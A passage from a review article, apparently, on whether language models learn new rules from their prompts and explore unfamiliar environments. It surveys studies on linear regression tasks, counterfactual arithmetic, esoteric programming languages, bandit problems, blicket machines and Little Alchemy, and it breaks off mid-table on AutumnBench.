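$X$ stacks the example inputs in rows, $y$ is the column of targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the $\sigma^2 I$ term, the formula would give the ordinary best-fitting line. That term pulls the estimate towards zero when there is little data. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

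For example, suppose $w$ is a single number and the model was trained only on $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. The new task has $w = 3$, and the prompt shows $x = 1$, $y = 3$. The discrete estimator weights the candidates 1 and −1 in proportion to $e^{-8}$ and $e^{-32}$, so its estimate is almost exactly 1, and more examples move it even closer to 1. Ridge regression estimates $3/1.25 = 2.4$ after one example and $12/4.25 \approx 2.8$ after four identical ones. Ridge regression can therefore reach a value that was absent from training, whereas the discrete estimator can only recognise the values it was trained on.

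With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed like the discrete estimator, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression much sooner than the discrete estimator's did.

The effect of training longer on the same tasks depended on the number of tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training made the model specialise in those tasks, as one would expect. Most surprisingly, above the threshold, more training brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though the discrete estimator would have had a lower error on the training tasks.

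Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. On these tasks, a model trained on 32 tasks did no better than the discrete estimator, while one trained on $2^{15}$ did as well as ridge regression. They also tried blurring the discrete estimator by replacing each remembered task with a small cloud of similar ones. This did not account for the models' success on new tasks, so the transformers weren't just remembering the training tasks imprecisely. The threshold only doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

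This is a clear case of a network inferring a rule that isn't in its weights, but the new rules all have the same form as the old ones. The network learned how to fit a linear relationship during training, and the prompt supplied the particular numbers. An unfamiliar game would be more like a prompt in which the relationship might not be linear and nobody has said what the inputs are. Raventós and colleagues see their result as a reason to hope that language models can solve tasks quite unlike their training text, but they note that it is unclear how to count the tasks in text.

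### Why in-context learning appears and fades

Training data also affects whether a network learns in context at all. According to Pan and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) identified three properties that help, in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*: items occur in bursts, the same item can have several labels, and many classes are rare. Natural language has all three. For example, a surname may appear twenty times in one news story and hardly ever elsewhere, so a network benefits from learning who the person is from the story itself.

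The ability can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) found that small networks first learned to use the context but, with further training, went back to relying on information stored in their weights.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the appearance and the fading as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They trained transformers on three kinds of task (regression, classification, and predicting which ball comes next from an urn) and compared their predictions with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks in the training set, like the discrete estimator. The generalising predictor considers the whole range the tasks came from, like ridge regression. Their formula for the log odds that a network behaves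 like the memorising predictor is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

$N$ is the amount of training, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is how much more complex that predictor is, measured by raising the length of each predictor's shortest program to the power $\beta$ and taking the difference. Nobody can compute these lengths, which are the same kind that Chollet's formula uses, so the researchers approximated them by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

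Early in training, $N$ is small and the complexity term dominates. A memorising predictor has to store every task, while a generalising one needs only a short procedure, so the network generalises. But the memorising predictor makes smaller errors on the training tasks, and this advantage counts for more as training continues. Eventually the first term overtakes the second and the network begins to memorise. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the crossover point:

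$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before memorisation took over. More tasks make memorisation more complex, so the model generalises for longer. If there are so many tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the model may never switch to memorisation.

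The formula predicted the networks' behaviour very closely with only three fitted constants, including under training conditions the researchers had not used for fitting. They have tested it only on small networks, in settings where two predictors explain nearly all of the networks' behaviour, and large language models could use many more strategies.

When there are many tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks still drift slowly towards memorisation, whereas Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold keep moving towards ridge regression, even in a run four times as long. The drifting networks were predicting balls drawn from urns, so the difference in results may come from the task.

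Both groups found that networks with more capacity memorise more readily when the number of tasks is fixed. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger language models learn more from abstract labels. One possible explanation is that ordinary text contains far more tasks than even the largest of those models could memorise, so extra capacity improved learning from the prompt instead.

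### Addition in base 9

Large models can't be retrained from scratch for each experiment, so researchers test them by changing the rules of familiar tasks. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) called these counterfactual tasks. One was two-digit addition in base 9, which has no digit 9 and where a 1 in the second column from the right is worth nine. To add 46 and 35, we start with $6 + 5 = 11$, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then $4 + 3 + 1 = 8$, so the answer is 82. Someone who used ordinary base-10 arithmetic would write 81.

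Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as in base 10 except for when to carry. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9, though it still did far better than chance, so it could use the changed rule to some extent. Wu and colleagues also checked that models understood the new base by asking them for the next number after a given one. All the models they tested were better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Base 16 is a much bigger change from base 10 than base 11 is, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than the size of the change.

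A drop like GPT-4's has at least two possible explanations. The model may not have learned the new rule, or it may have learned it but kept reverting to a strong habit. People revert to habits too. Someone who has just learned base 9 will sometimes carry at ten, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't learn rules.

Changing the labels in a prompt can help separate learning a new rule from recognising a familiar one. If a prompt consistently calls good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive", the model has as much to learn as when the labels are 0 and 1, but the right answers contradict what it learned in training. Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* that small models ignore flipped labels, while large models can override their earlier training. The large models could also learn labels unrelated to the text, such as "foo" and "bar".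 Further training to follow instructions made models better at learning new labels, but strengthened their old associations even more.

Even so, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen and colleagues, 2023) found that flipped labels usually left LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate than normal labels, even with as many examples as the context could hold. Pan and colleagues had found much smaller losses with abstract labels for the largest GPT-3 and OPT models. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that associations learned in training cause some of the loss with flipped labels. A drop in accuracy when the rules change is therefore poor evidence that a model learned nothing, unless the model also fails when the new rule doesn't conflict with those associations.

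A model's habit of applying familiar rules still affects whether it acts correctly. If it mistakes a new game for one it knows, it will play badly, even if it could have learned the real rules.

### A language from one grammar book

Models have much less habit to overcome when they are tested on a nearly unknown language. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a small set of translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same material scored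 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested the book's explanations separately from its example sentences and their translations. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences, so it is weak evidence that the models had learned the grammar from the explanations. An ordinary translation program trained on such sentences did about as well as a language model with the book. A compact description of a language's grammatical features did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

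The models had still learned something from the prompt, because they could not have known the Kalamang words otherwise. But a translator can score well by reusing words and phrases from similar sentences, without working out a rule such as where the verb goes. A good translation score therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned such rules.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from supplied material on a much wider range of subjects. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that models were unlikely to know. They invented some of this information, such as the legal system of a fictional country, made some by altering real facts and definitions, and took the rest from obscure and very recent material. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens. In the 1,899 tasks, the model must decide a case, follow a procedure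 or find a law in experimental data.

When the researchers withheld the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, the ten models averaged 17.2%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, reached 23.7%. So nearly every success depended on information from the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models only recall what they already know. Dou and colleagues point out, however, that only the knowledge is new, and the model reasons about it in ways it had already learned.

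In one task, the context contains the manual for a fictional drone company's control software, and the user demands an urgent delivery of hazardous material using a function called force_launch_override(), which doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function and offered an alternative. But it left out the manual's step for requesting airspace, and didn't fill in which drone to send or where to send it. It met two of the four criteria, so the task counted as a failure.

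This all-or-nothing scoring makes the low percentages hard to interpret. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and the model must meet all of them. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each one independently, it would still solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused it and 35% broke formatting instructions (one answer can do all three). A model can therefore learn the laws of a fictional country and still fail the task because it left out a required heading.

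Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering a law from data is harder for models than applying a stated rule. On average, the models solved 11.8% of the tasks that involved data or simulated environments, about 6 percentage points below the other categories. But results varied widely within both kinds of task, which makes the conclusion less certain. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those with observational records, and most models scored below 11% in simulated environments. Among the tasks with stated rules, every model solved more than 29% of those that applied laws and regulations, where the main step is often finding the right provision, but most solved fewer than 15% of those with an invented mathematical system.

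More reasoning made only a modest difference. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks on a low reasoning setting and 23.7% on a high one. Its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 5.6 points lower, partly because it lost track of causes and effects in long material and broke stated constraints. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores don't cover the strongest current systems.

Later work makes missing information an unlikely explanation. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the items in specifications for CL-bench tasks to something in the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements. Yet twelve existing methods for helping models use their context did little better than giving them the full context. *CLBench-V*, which tests models with pictures, gave a similar result. The best of six recent models scored 0.28 overall, and the model that was best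 at acquiring new knowledge was not the best at applying it.

### Programming in Brainfuck

Programming languages have an advantage over manuals and legal cases because a computer can run the answer and check it exactly. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub as Brainfuck, and more than 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

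The 80 problems in *EsoLang-Bench* range from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. When given the documentation for an esoteric language and one attempt at each program, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When models could run their programs and revise them up to five times, the best result rose to 11.2%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. In a workshop version of the paper, Sharma and Chopra concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what models know from training and does not enable genuine learning.

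Results from a few months later make that conclusion look too strong. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. This time each model worked in a coding harness where it could edit files, keep notes and helper programs from one problem to the next, and run its code any number of times. It could submit up to three answers per problem and was told only how many hidden tests each one passed.

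| Model | Ordinary software repairs (%) | Whitespace (%) | Shakespeare (%) | Befunge-98 (%) | Brainfuck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 |

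The first column of scores comes from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real repairs to Python projects. The six models score within 7 points of each other on it, but their averages in the esoteric languages range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5.4 at repairing Python projects but solves almost nothing in three of the four esoteric languages. Scarce training data can't fully explain the low scores, because every model did best in Whitespace, even though Brainfuck has about 16 times as many repositories.

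The strongest models rarely wrote Brainfuck directly. After one program it had written directly failed, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. The generated code was thirteen times as long as the failed attempt and passed every test. In Python, the model could name memory cells and reuse pieces that worked, instead of tracking everything in a long string of symbols. Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

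GPT-5.4's results on the 80 Brainfuck problems show how much depended on the working conditions.

| Conditions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2 |
| Documentation and three examples | 2 |
| Up to five attempts with error messages | 5 |
| Full harness, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Full harness, generating Brainfuck from another language | 79 |

The conditions differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of any single tool. It shows, however, that 2 out of 80 was a poor measure of what the model could do with the same documentation. In the single-answer tests, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but did the wrong thing, often because the model was off by one memory cell or sent the program the wrong way across the grid. This points to a third explanation for low scores, besides failing to learn the rule and slipping into habit,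 which is that a model can know what every command does and still make a mistake somewhere in a thousand of them.

In Whitespace and Shakespeare, by contrast, at least 70% of the single answers could not run because they broke the rules of the language. Whitespace programs, for example, often contained visible characters. Yet the same model solved every problem in both languages when it could test its work, so it could use feedback to work out what it had failed to learn from the documentation alone.

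This success depended on stored knowledge. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it generated Brainfuck from JavaScript or Rust as from Python, but it already knew all three languages. It had probably also seen some Brainfuck in training, and perhaps other people's programs for generating it. The test therefore shows that the model can combine familiar methods with rules it has barely practised, but it doesn't show that the model can learn a language from nothing.

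Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the strategy to the weaker models. Written advice to build a generator and reuse tested parts left Claude Sonnet 4.6 solving 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. A small library of working helper code raised its score to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5's only from 4 to 7. The library contained no solved problems, but it had tested code for doing arithmetic and printing numbers in Brainfuck, which a learner would otherwise have to work out. Sonnet's improvement therefore shows that it could use this code, but not that it could have come up with it.

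Allowing more test runs didn't close the gap between models either. On their project page, Sharma and colleagues report results with limits of 3, 5, 15 and 30 test runs per problem, and with no limit. Opus improved as the limit rose, while Haiku stayed near the bottom even with unlimited runs. Opus also needed fewer tokens than Sonnet to solve the first 20 problems, because it found a reusable method early that made later problems less work. Both models had unlimited test runs, so the difference came from how each one used the results.

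## Do models choose actions that tell them what they need to know?

A model could learn well from prepared text, such as the Kalamang grammar or the Brainfuck documentation, and still explore poorly. Researchers therefore study exploration using tasks with simple rules, so that the main difficulty is deciding what to try.

### Two buttons

The simplest of these tasks is the bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. Suppose a player has 500 presses to divide between two buttons. The red button gives one point 60% of the time and the blue button gives one point 40% of the time, but the player doesn't know this. Each press reveals only whether that button gave a point that time. The player wants to exploit what they have learned by pressing the button with the better record. They also need to explore by pressing the other button, because it may be better than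 its record suggests.

Regret measures how much a player loses by not knowing the best button from the start:

$$R_T = T\mu^{*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of presses, $\mu^{*}$ is the best button's average payment, and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payment of the button the player chose on press $t$. In this example, every press of the blue button adds 0.2 points of regret.

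A greedy player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the higher average. There is a 16% chance ($0.4 \times 0.4$) that red pays nothing on its first press and blue pays. Red's average is then 0, and blue's can never fall to 0 because blue has already paid once. The player therefore presses blue for the rest of the game and has about 100 points of regret after 500 presses. A longer game wouldn't help, since the player never learns anything more about red.

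A more patient player presses each button 50 times and then commits to the one that did better. Pressing blue 50 times loses 10 points, and the roughly 2% chance of committing to the wrong button adds nearly 2 more on average, for a total of about 12. The greedy player loses at least 16 points on average from that one kind of bad start alone.

Better methods adjust how much they explore as they go. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) gives each button $a$ the score

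$$\hat{\mu}_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

and presses the button with the highest score. $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the button's average so far, $n_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, $t$ is the total number of presses, and $c$ sets how much to explore. Suppose red has paid nothing in one press and blue has paid four times in nine. With $c = 1$, red scores about 1.52 and blue about 0.95, so the player goes back to red. Another standard method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible payment rate for each button at random, given its record, and presses the button with the highest draw.

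### GPT-4 with five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The prompt described the game and what had happened so far. The researchers wrote 32 versions of it, which varied the story, whether there was a hint about the need to explore, and whether the history listed every past round or gave a count and average for each button. The versions also varied whether the model reasoned step by step and whether it answered with one button or with probabilities. They ran GPT-4, the most expensive model, on only some of the versions.

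With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never pressed it again in over 60% of its 500-round runs. With some prompts that asked for probabilities, it failed in the opposite way and kept pressing all five buttons about equally instead of favoring the best one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse overall.

The only combination that avoided both failures used GPT-4, a hint to explore, the summary of each button's record, and step-by-step reasoning with a reminder at the end of the prompt. The researchers then ran this combination 40 times for 200 rounds and compared it with the same prompt without the summary.

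| Player | Runs that never used the best button in the second half (%) | Median reward (0 = a poor button throughout, 1 = the best) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0 | 0.59 |
| UCB | 2 | 0.70 |
| Greedy | 47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with summary | 3 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 with full list of rounds | 12 | 0.65 |

The evidence that the summary helps is weaker than it looks, because 12% and 3% of 40 runs are about five runs and one run. GPT-4 also had a higher median reward without the summary. Krishnamurthy and colleagues counted abandoned buttons because reward is too noisy over so few rounds. For example, the greedy player had a respectable median reward even though it abandoned the best button in nearly half its runs.

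The summary gave GPT-4 no new information, since the model could have calculated the counts and averages from the full list. If the summary helped, part of GPT-4's difficulty was keeping track of its evidence. This difficulty is easy to fix in a bandit problem, where what to count is known in advance, but a player in an unfamiliar game must first discover which events to count.

GPT-4 did much better on an easier version with four buttons, where the best button gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The greedy player also did much better on this version, so a good score on an easy bandit is weak evidence that a model explores.

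### The right calculation and the wrong button

A model might explore badly because it doesn't know a good strategy. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested this explanation on Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. In 50 rounds with ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the larger two tried 65%. They rarely tried a new button after the first ten rounds. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, each tried only about a quarter of the ten buttons.

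The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its history, even when that action earned low rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this but still favoured the best action it had already tried.

The researchers then asked the largest model to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's score, and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time. But even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best button it had already tried. By the researchers' definitions, these two choices differ only while some buttons remain untried, so the model often worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

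This supports treating exploration as separate from knowledge, at least if knowledge means being able to state and calculate a good strategy. The errors were mostly presses of one kind of button, whereas careless slips would have been spread across many. This counts against the objection that the models were just failing to carry out their own plans, as language models often do whether or not the plan involves exploring. The result resembles GPT-4's trouble with base 9, where a strong habit may have overridden a rule the model understood. Schmied and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to larger models, but they tested only small and medium ones.

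### Which objects turn on the machine?

Each button in a bandit has its own payment rate, so the player learns nothing about the other buttons by pressing one. In most unfamiliar environments, the player has to find out how things work together. Developmental psychologists study this with a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule, any single blicket turns on the light. Under an "and" rule, all the blickets must be on the machine at once.

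The choice of test matters because a player who tries one object at a time will never see the light turn on under an "and" rule with two blickets. If the player also assumes an "or" rule, they will conclude that none of the objects is a blicket.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could move one object on or off the machine per step, for up to 32 steps, and then had to say which objects were blickets. With eight objects and two possible rules, there are $2^9 = 512$ candidate explanations. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that chose the action $x$ with the highest expected information gain,

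$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(p(F)) - H(p(F \mid x, y))\big]$$

where $F$ is the true explanation, $y$ is whether the light comes on, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The player who kept halving 1,024 candidate rules was choosing actions in the same way.

The program always found the answer, and it needed about as many actions under "and" as under "or". The models did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under "and" than under "or". The more a model's actions reduced uncertainty, the more often it identified the blickets, and the reduction in uncertainty predicted success better than the number of different combinations it had tried.

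GX-Chen and colleagues separated choosing evidence from interpreting it by giving every model the same records of other players' tests. All the models did better under the "and" rule with the program's record than with GPT-4o's, so poor exploration had caused some of their errors. DeepSeek-R1 was almost perfect with the program's record, but when choosing its own actions it sometimes eliminated candidates more slowly than a random player. GPT-4o explored best among the models, but even with ideal evidence it did worse under "and" than under "or". The results for these two models are therefore close to a double dissociation between choosing evidence and interpreting it, though only on one simple task.

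Stored knowledge may also have made the models explore badly. After seeing evidence for an "and" rule, four-year-olds applied it to new objects, whereas adults and most of the models favoured an "or" rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from text written by adults. If so, their training affected which tests they chose.

The models also stopped sooner under "or" than under "and", while children in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022) took almost the same number of actions under both rules (12.39 and 12.45). Stopping sooner may be reasonable, since a player who has already found the answer gains nothing from more tests.

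Blicket machines are also unusually free of noise, because the light always follows the rule. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces games that include problems from real science, such as measurement errors, unrepresentative samples and hidden causes.

### Combining fire and water

Knowledge is much more useful in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements in pairs to make new ones, starting with water, fire, earth and air. For example, fire and water make steam. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, so trying pairs at random soon stops working.

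In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave each model 500 attempts. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 found 9 elements, the 70-billion-weight version found 25, and GPT-4o found 35. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average of 42, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177.

However, the comparison with the human average favors the models, which had about three times as many attempts as the average person. The 29,493 human players made about 4.7 million attempts, or roughly 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before reaching 500. The comparison therefore exaggerates o1's lead and understates how far GPT-4o fell behind.

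The researchers used two quantities, uncertainty and empowerment, to explain which elements a player chose. Uncertainty is high for elements the player has rarely used, much like the bonus in UCB. Empowerment estimates how many further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to only one. People's choices depended on both quantities, and o1's depended on empowerment even more than people's did. The other models in the main comparison mostly tried rarely used elements, and their choices depended very little on empowerment.

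The title of the paper comes from an analysis of the larger Llama model's internal activity. Signals related to uncertainty and to the eventual choice were strongest in the first two layers, while those related to empowerment peaked at layer 72. Pan, Xie and Wilson suggest that the model chooses before it has processed empowerment. The evidence for this is mostly correlational, and they say the underlying cause is unclear.

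Little Alchemy cannot separate exploration from knowledge, because a player needs to know what things are to guess what they might make. On its 200th attempt, DeepSeek-R1 combined a city with water, reasoning that the result might be a port or a harbour. The attempt failed, but it was a sensible guess that a player without that knowledge couldn't have made. Training data may also have included lists of the game's recipes. But everyday knowledge didn't ensure that a model made good guesses. GPT-4o also has everyday knowledge of cities and harbours, and it found only a fifth as many elements as o1.

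### Newer models asking questions

Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models on games in which they must ask for missing information. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces 474 games about sets, sequences, trees and graphs. The model is given the rules but not the hidden arrangement, and it asks questions until it is ready to submit an answer.

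| Model | Games solved (%) | Average turns when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 10.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.5 solved almost the same share of games, but Claude took nearly twice as many turns on average. The success rate alone does not show this difference in how much each model learned per question. However, the averages cover only successful games, so a model that solves mostly easy ones can look efficient.

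GPT-5.4 solved fewer than half of these games, although it had solved nearly every problem in the esoteric programming languages when it could test its code. Part of the low score may reflect formatting errors rather than poor exploration, because a badly formatted message ends a game immediately and counts as a failure.

Fan and colleagues also had the game give a false answer to a model's second question and correct it on the next turn. Success fell much further than when they added irrelevant text. Early guesses about an unfamiliar environment are often wrong, so a good explorer must be able to revise them.

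*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 46 puzzles that describe a strange situation and ask for the hidden explanation. Six models solved none of them without asking questions. With 20 rounds of yes-or-no questions and guesses, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3-Max 4.3%. The models could therefore get useful information by asking, but usually not enough to solve the puzzles. Several of the six were smaller, faster models, not their developers' strongest, and the puzzles also require a lot of everyday knowledge.

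### Outside help and training

Researchers have tried to improve exploration both by changing how a model works on a task and by training it. The simplest change in the bandit experiments was to make Gemma press every button once before choosing freely. Of the methods Schmied and colleagues compared that didn't involve imitating an expert, this produced the biggest improvement, and it brought the 27-billion-weight model close to UCB. The model could use information well once it had some from every button, and its main weakness was collecting it. This method works only if someone can list all the actions and it is practical for the model to try each one.

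GX-Chen and colleagues asked the model for several different explanations of the blicket machine, treated these as equally likely, and told it to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. The model then replaced the explanations that its observations had ruled out. With enough explanations to start from, the models explored better and no longer did worse under "and" than under "or". So the models could suggest the right explanations and test them, but didn't do so reliably unprompted. In Little Alchemy, however, detailed hints about strategy raised GPT-4o's count only from 35 to 43, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

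Models can also learn to explore by imitation. Nie and colleagues found in *EVOLvE* (2024) that language models do not explore bandits robustly. Schmied and colleagues used the bandits from that work to create 32,000 example games played by UCB, then trained the smallest Gemma model to copy UCB's choices. The model's regret fell to about UCB's level, whether or not the examples included written reasoning.

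In this case the model explored well because training had stored a procedure for exploring in its weights, but it still had to press the buttons to find out which was best. The two experiments with Gemma are compatible because exploration can come from stored knowledge, even though a model that can describe a strategy may not follow it.

Reinforcement learning, which gave the smallest Gemma model no examples to copy, raised the share of buttons it tried from 40% to about half. Rewards for points alone did not teach it to explore thoroughly, but an extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share to 70%.

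Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking by Doing*, used reinforcement learning on three grid-based tasks: navigating mazes, driving a taxi, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their method, WMAct, multiplies the reward by the share of actions that changed something and gradually reduces how many turns the model may take. After training, a model with 8 billion weights had to give a whole solution at once, without seeing the results of its moves. It solved 78.6% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 49.1% for a model that had given whole solutions at once during training. On puzzles with more boxes, the figures were 49.9% and 0.35%.

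These are large gains, but the model could no longer explore during the test. It had already learned the rules of Sokoban through interaction and stored them in its weights, so the test measured how well it could use that knowledge. Training in Sokoban also raised the model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 63.4% to 68.5%, with smaller gains in science and programming. This is evidence that reasoning skills transferred, but none of these problems required the model to gather information from an unfamiliar environment.

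The Gemma experiments also don't settle whether a habit of exploring transfers, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kinds of task. A test of transfer would have to let the trained model act freely in a game whose rules differ from those of every game it was trained on. WMAct's reward could even be a disadvantage there, because an action that changes nothing, though wasted in a familiar Sokoban puzzle, may be how a player discovers a wall in an unfamiliar game.

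## How is learning in an unfamiliar environment measured, and how do people compare?

Before language models could play games, researchers often used Atari games to test how machines learn, and compared the results with those of human players. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) and *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis et al., 2017) both point out that people learn these games quickly, while deep reinforcement learning at the time needed much longer training. Dubey and colleagues found the same kind of gap in their smaller game.

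Atari games have several weaknesses as a test of learning. An early web page for *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the systems trained on them couldn't generalise beyond memorised pixels and relied on assumptions that people had built in. It adds that these tests ignored efficiency and had no truly hidden games. A language model's training data probably also includes guides to the popular Atari games.

Two newer tests use purpose-built games. AutumnBench lets players explore as long as they like and then tests what they know about the environment. *ARC-AGI-3* counts every action from the start.

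### Exploring first, answering afterwards

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, a set of 43 grid worlds. Most are 16 by 16 cells, and each contains at most five types of object. Some resemble Atari or board games, and others simulate processes such as plants growing. In 17 of the worlds, the same action can have different results by chance. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell, or wait for one step.

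The player first explores with no goal, no points and no limit on actions, and can reset the world to its starting state at any time. The player knows what type of task is coming but not its details, such as which part of the grid it will involve. The test begins when the player chooses to stop exploring.

Each world has three tasks, for 129 in total. In the prediction task, the player watches a recording in which part of the grid is hidden towards the end, then picks which of six pictures belongs in the hidden part of the last frame. In the change-detection task, one rule changes during play, and the player must report the earliest step at which the change is visible. In the planning task, the player must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without using resets.

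Warrier and colleagues compare this with knowing your own kitchen. You can guess when the food in a covered pot will be done, notice that someone has moved the knives to a different drawer, and plan the steps of several recipes. A score in a single game wouldn't show such general knowledge, because a player can win by repeating moves that worked before without knowing why.

The researchers recruited 517 people online and gave each person five problems, so that every problem received 20 attempts. They gave five reasoning models one attempt at each problem and later added Claude Opus 4.6. People scored 90.2% overall, far higher than any model.

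| Model | Prediction (%) | Change detection (%) | Planning (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
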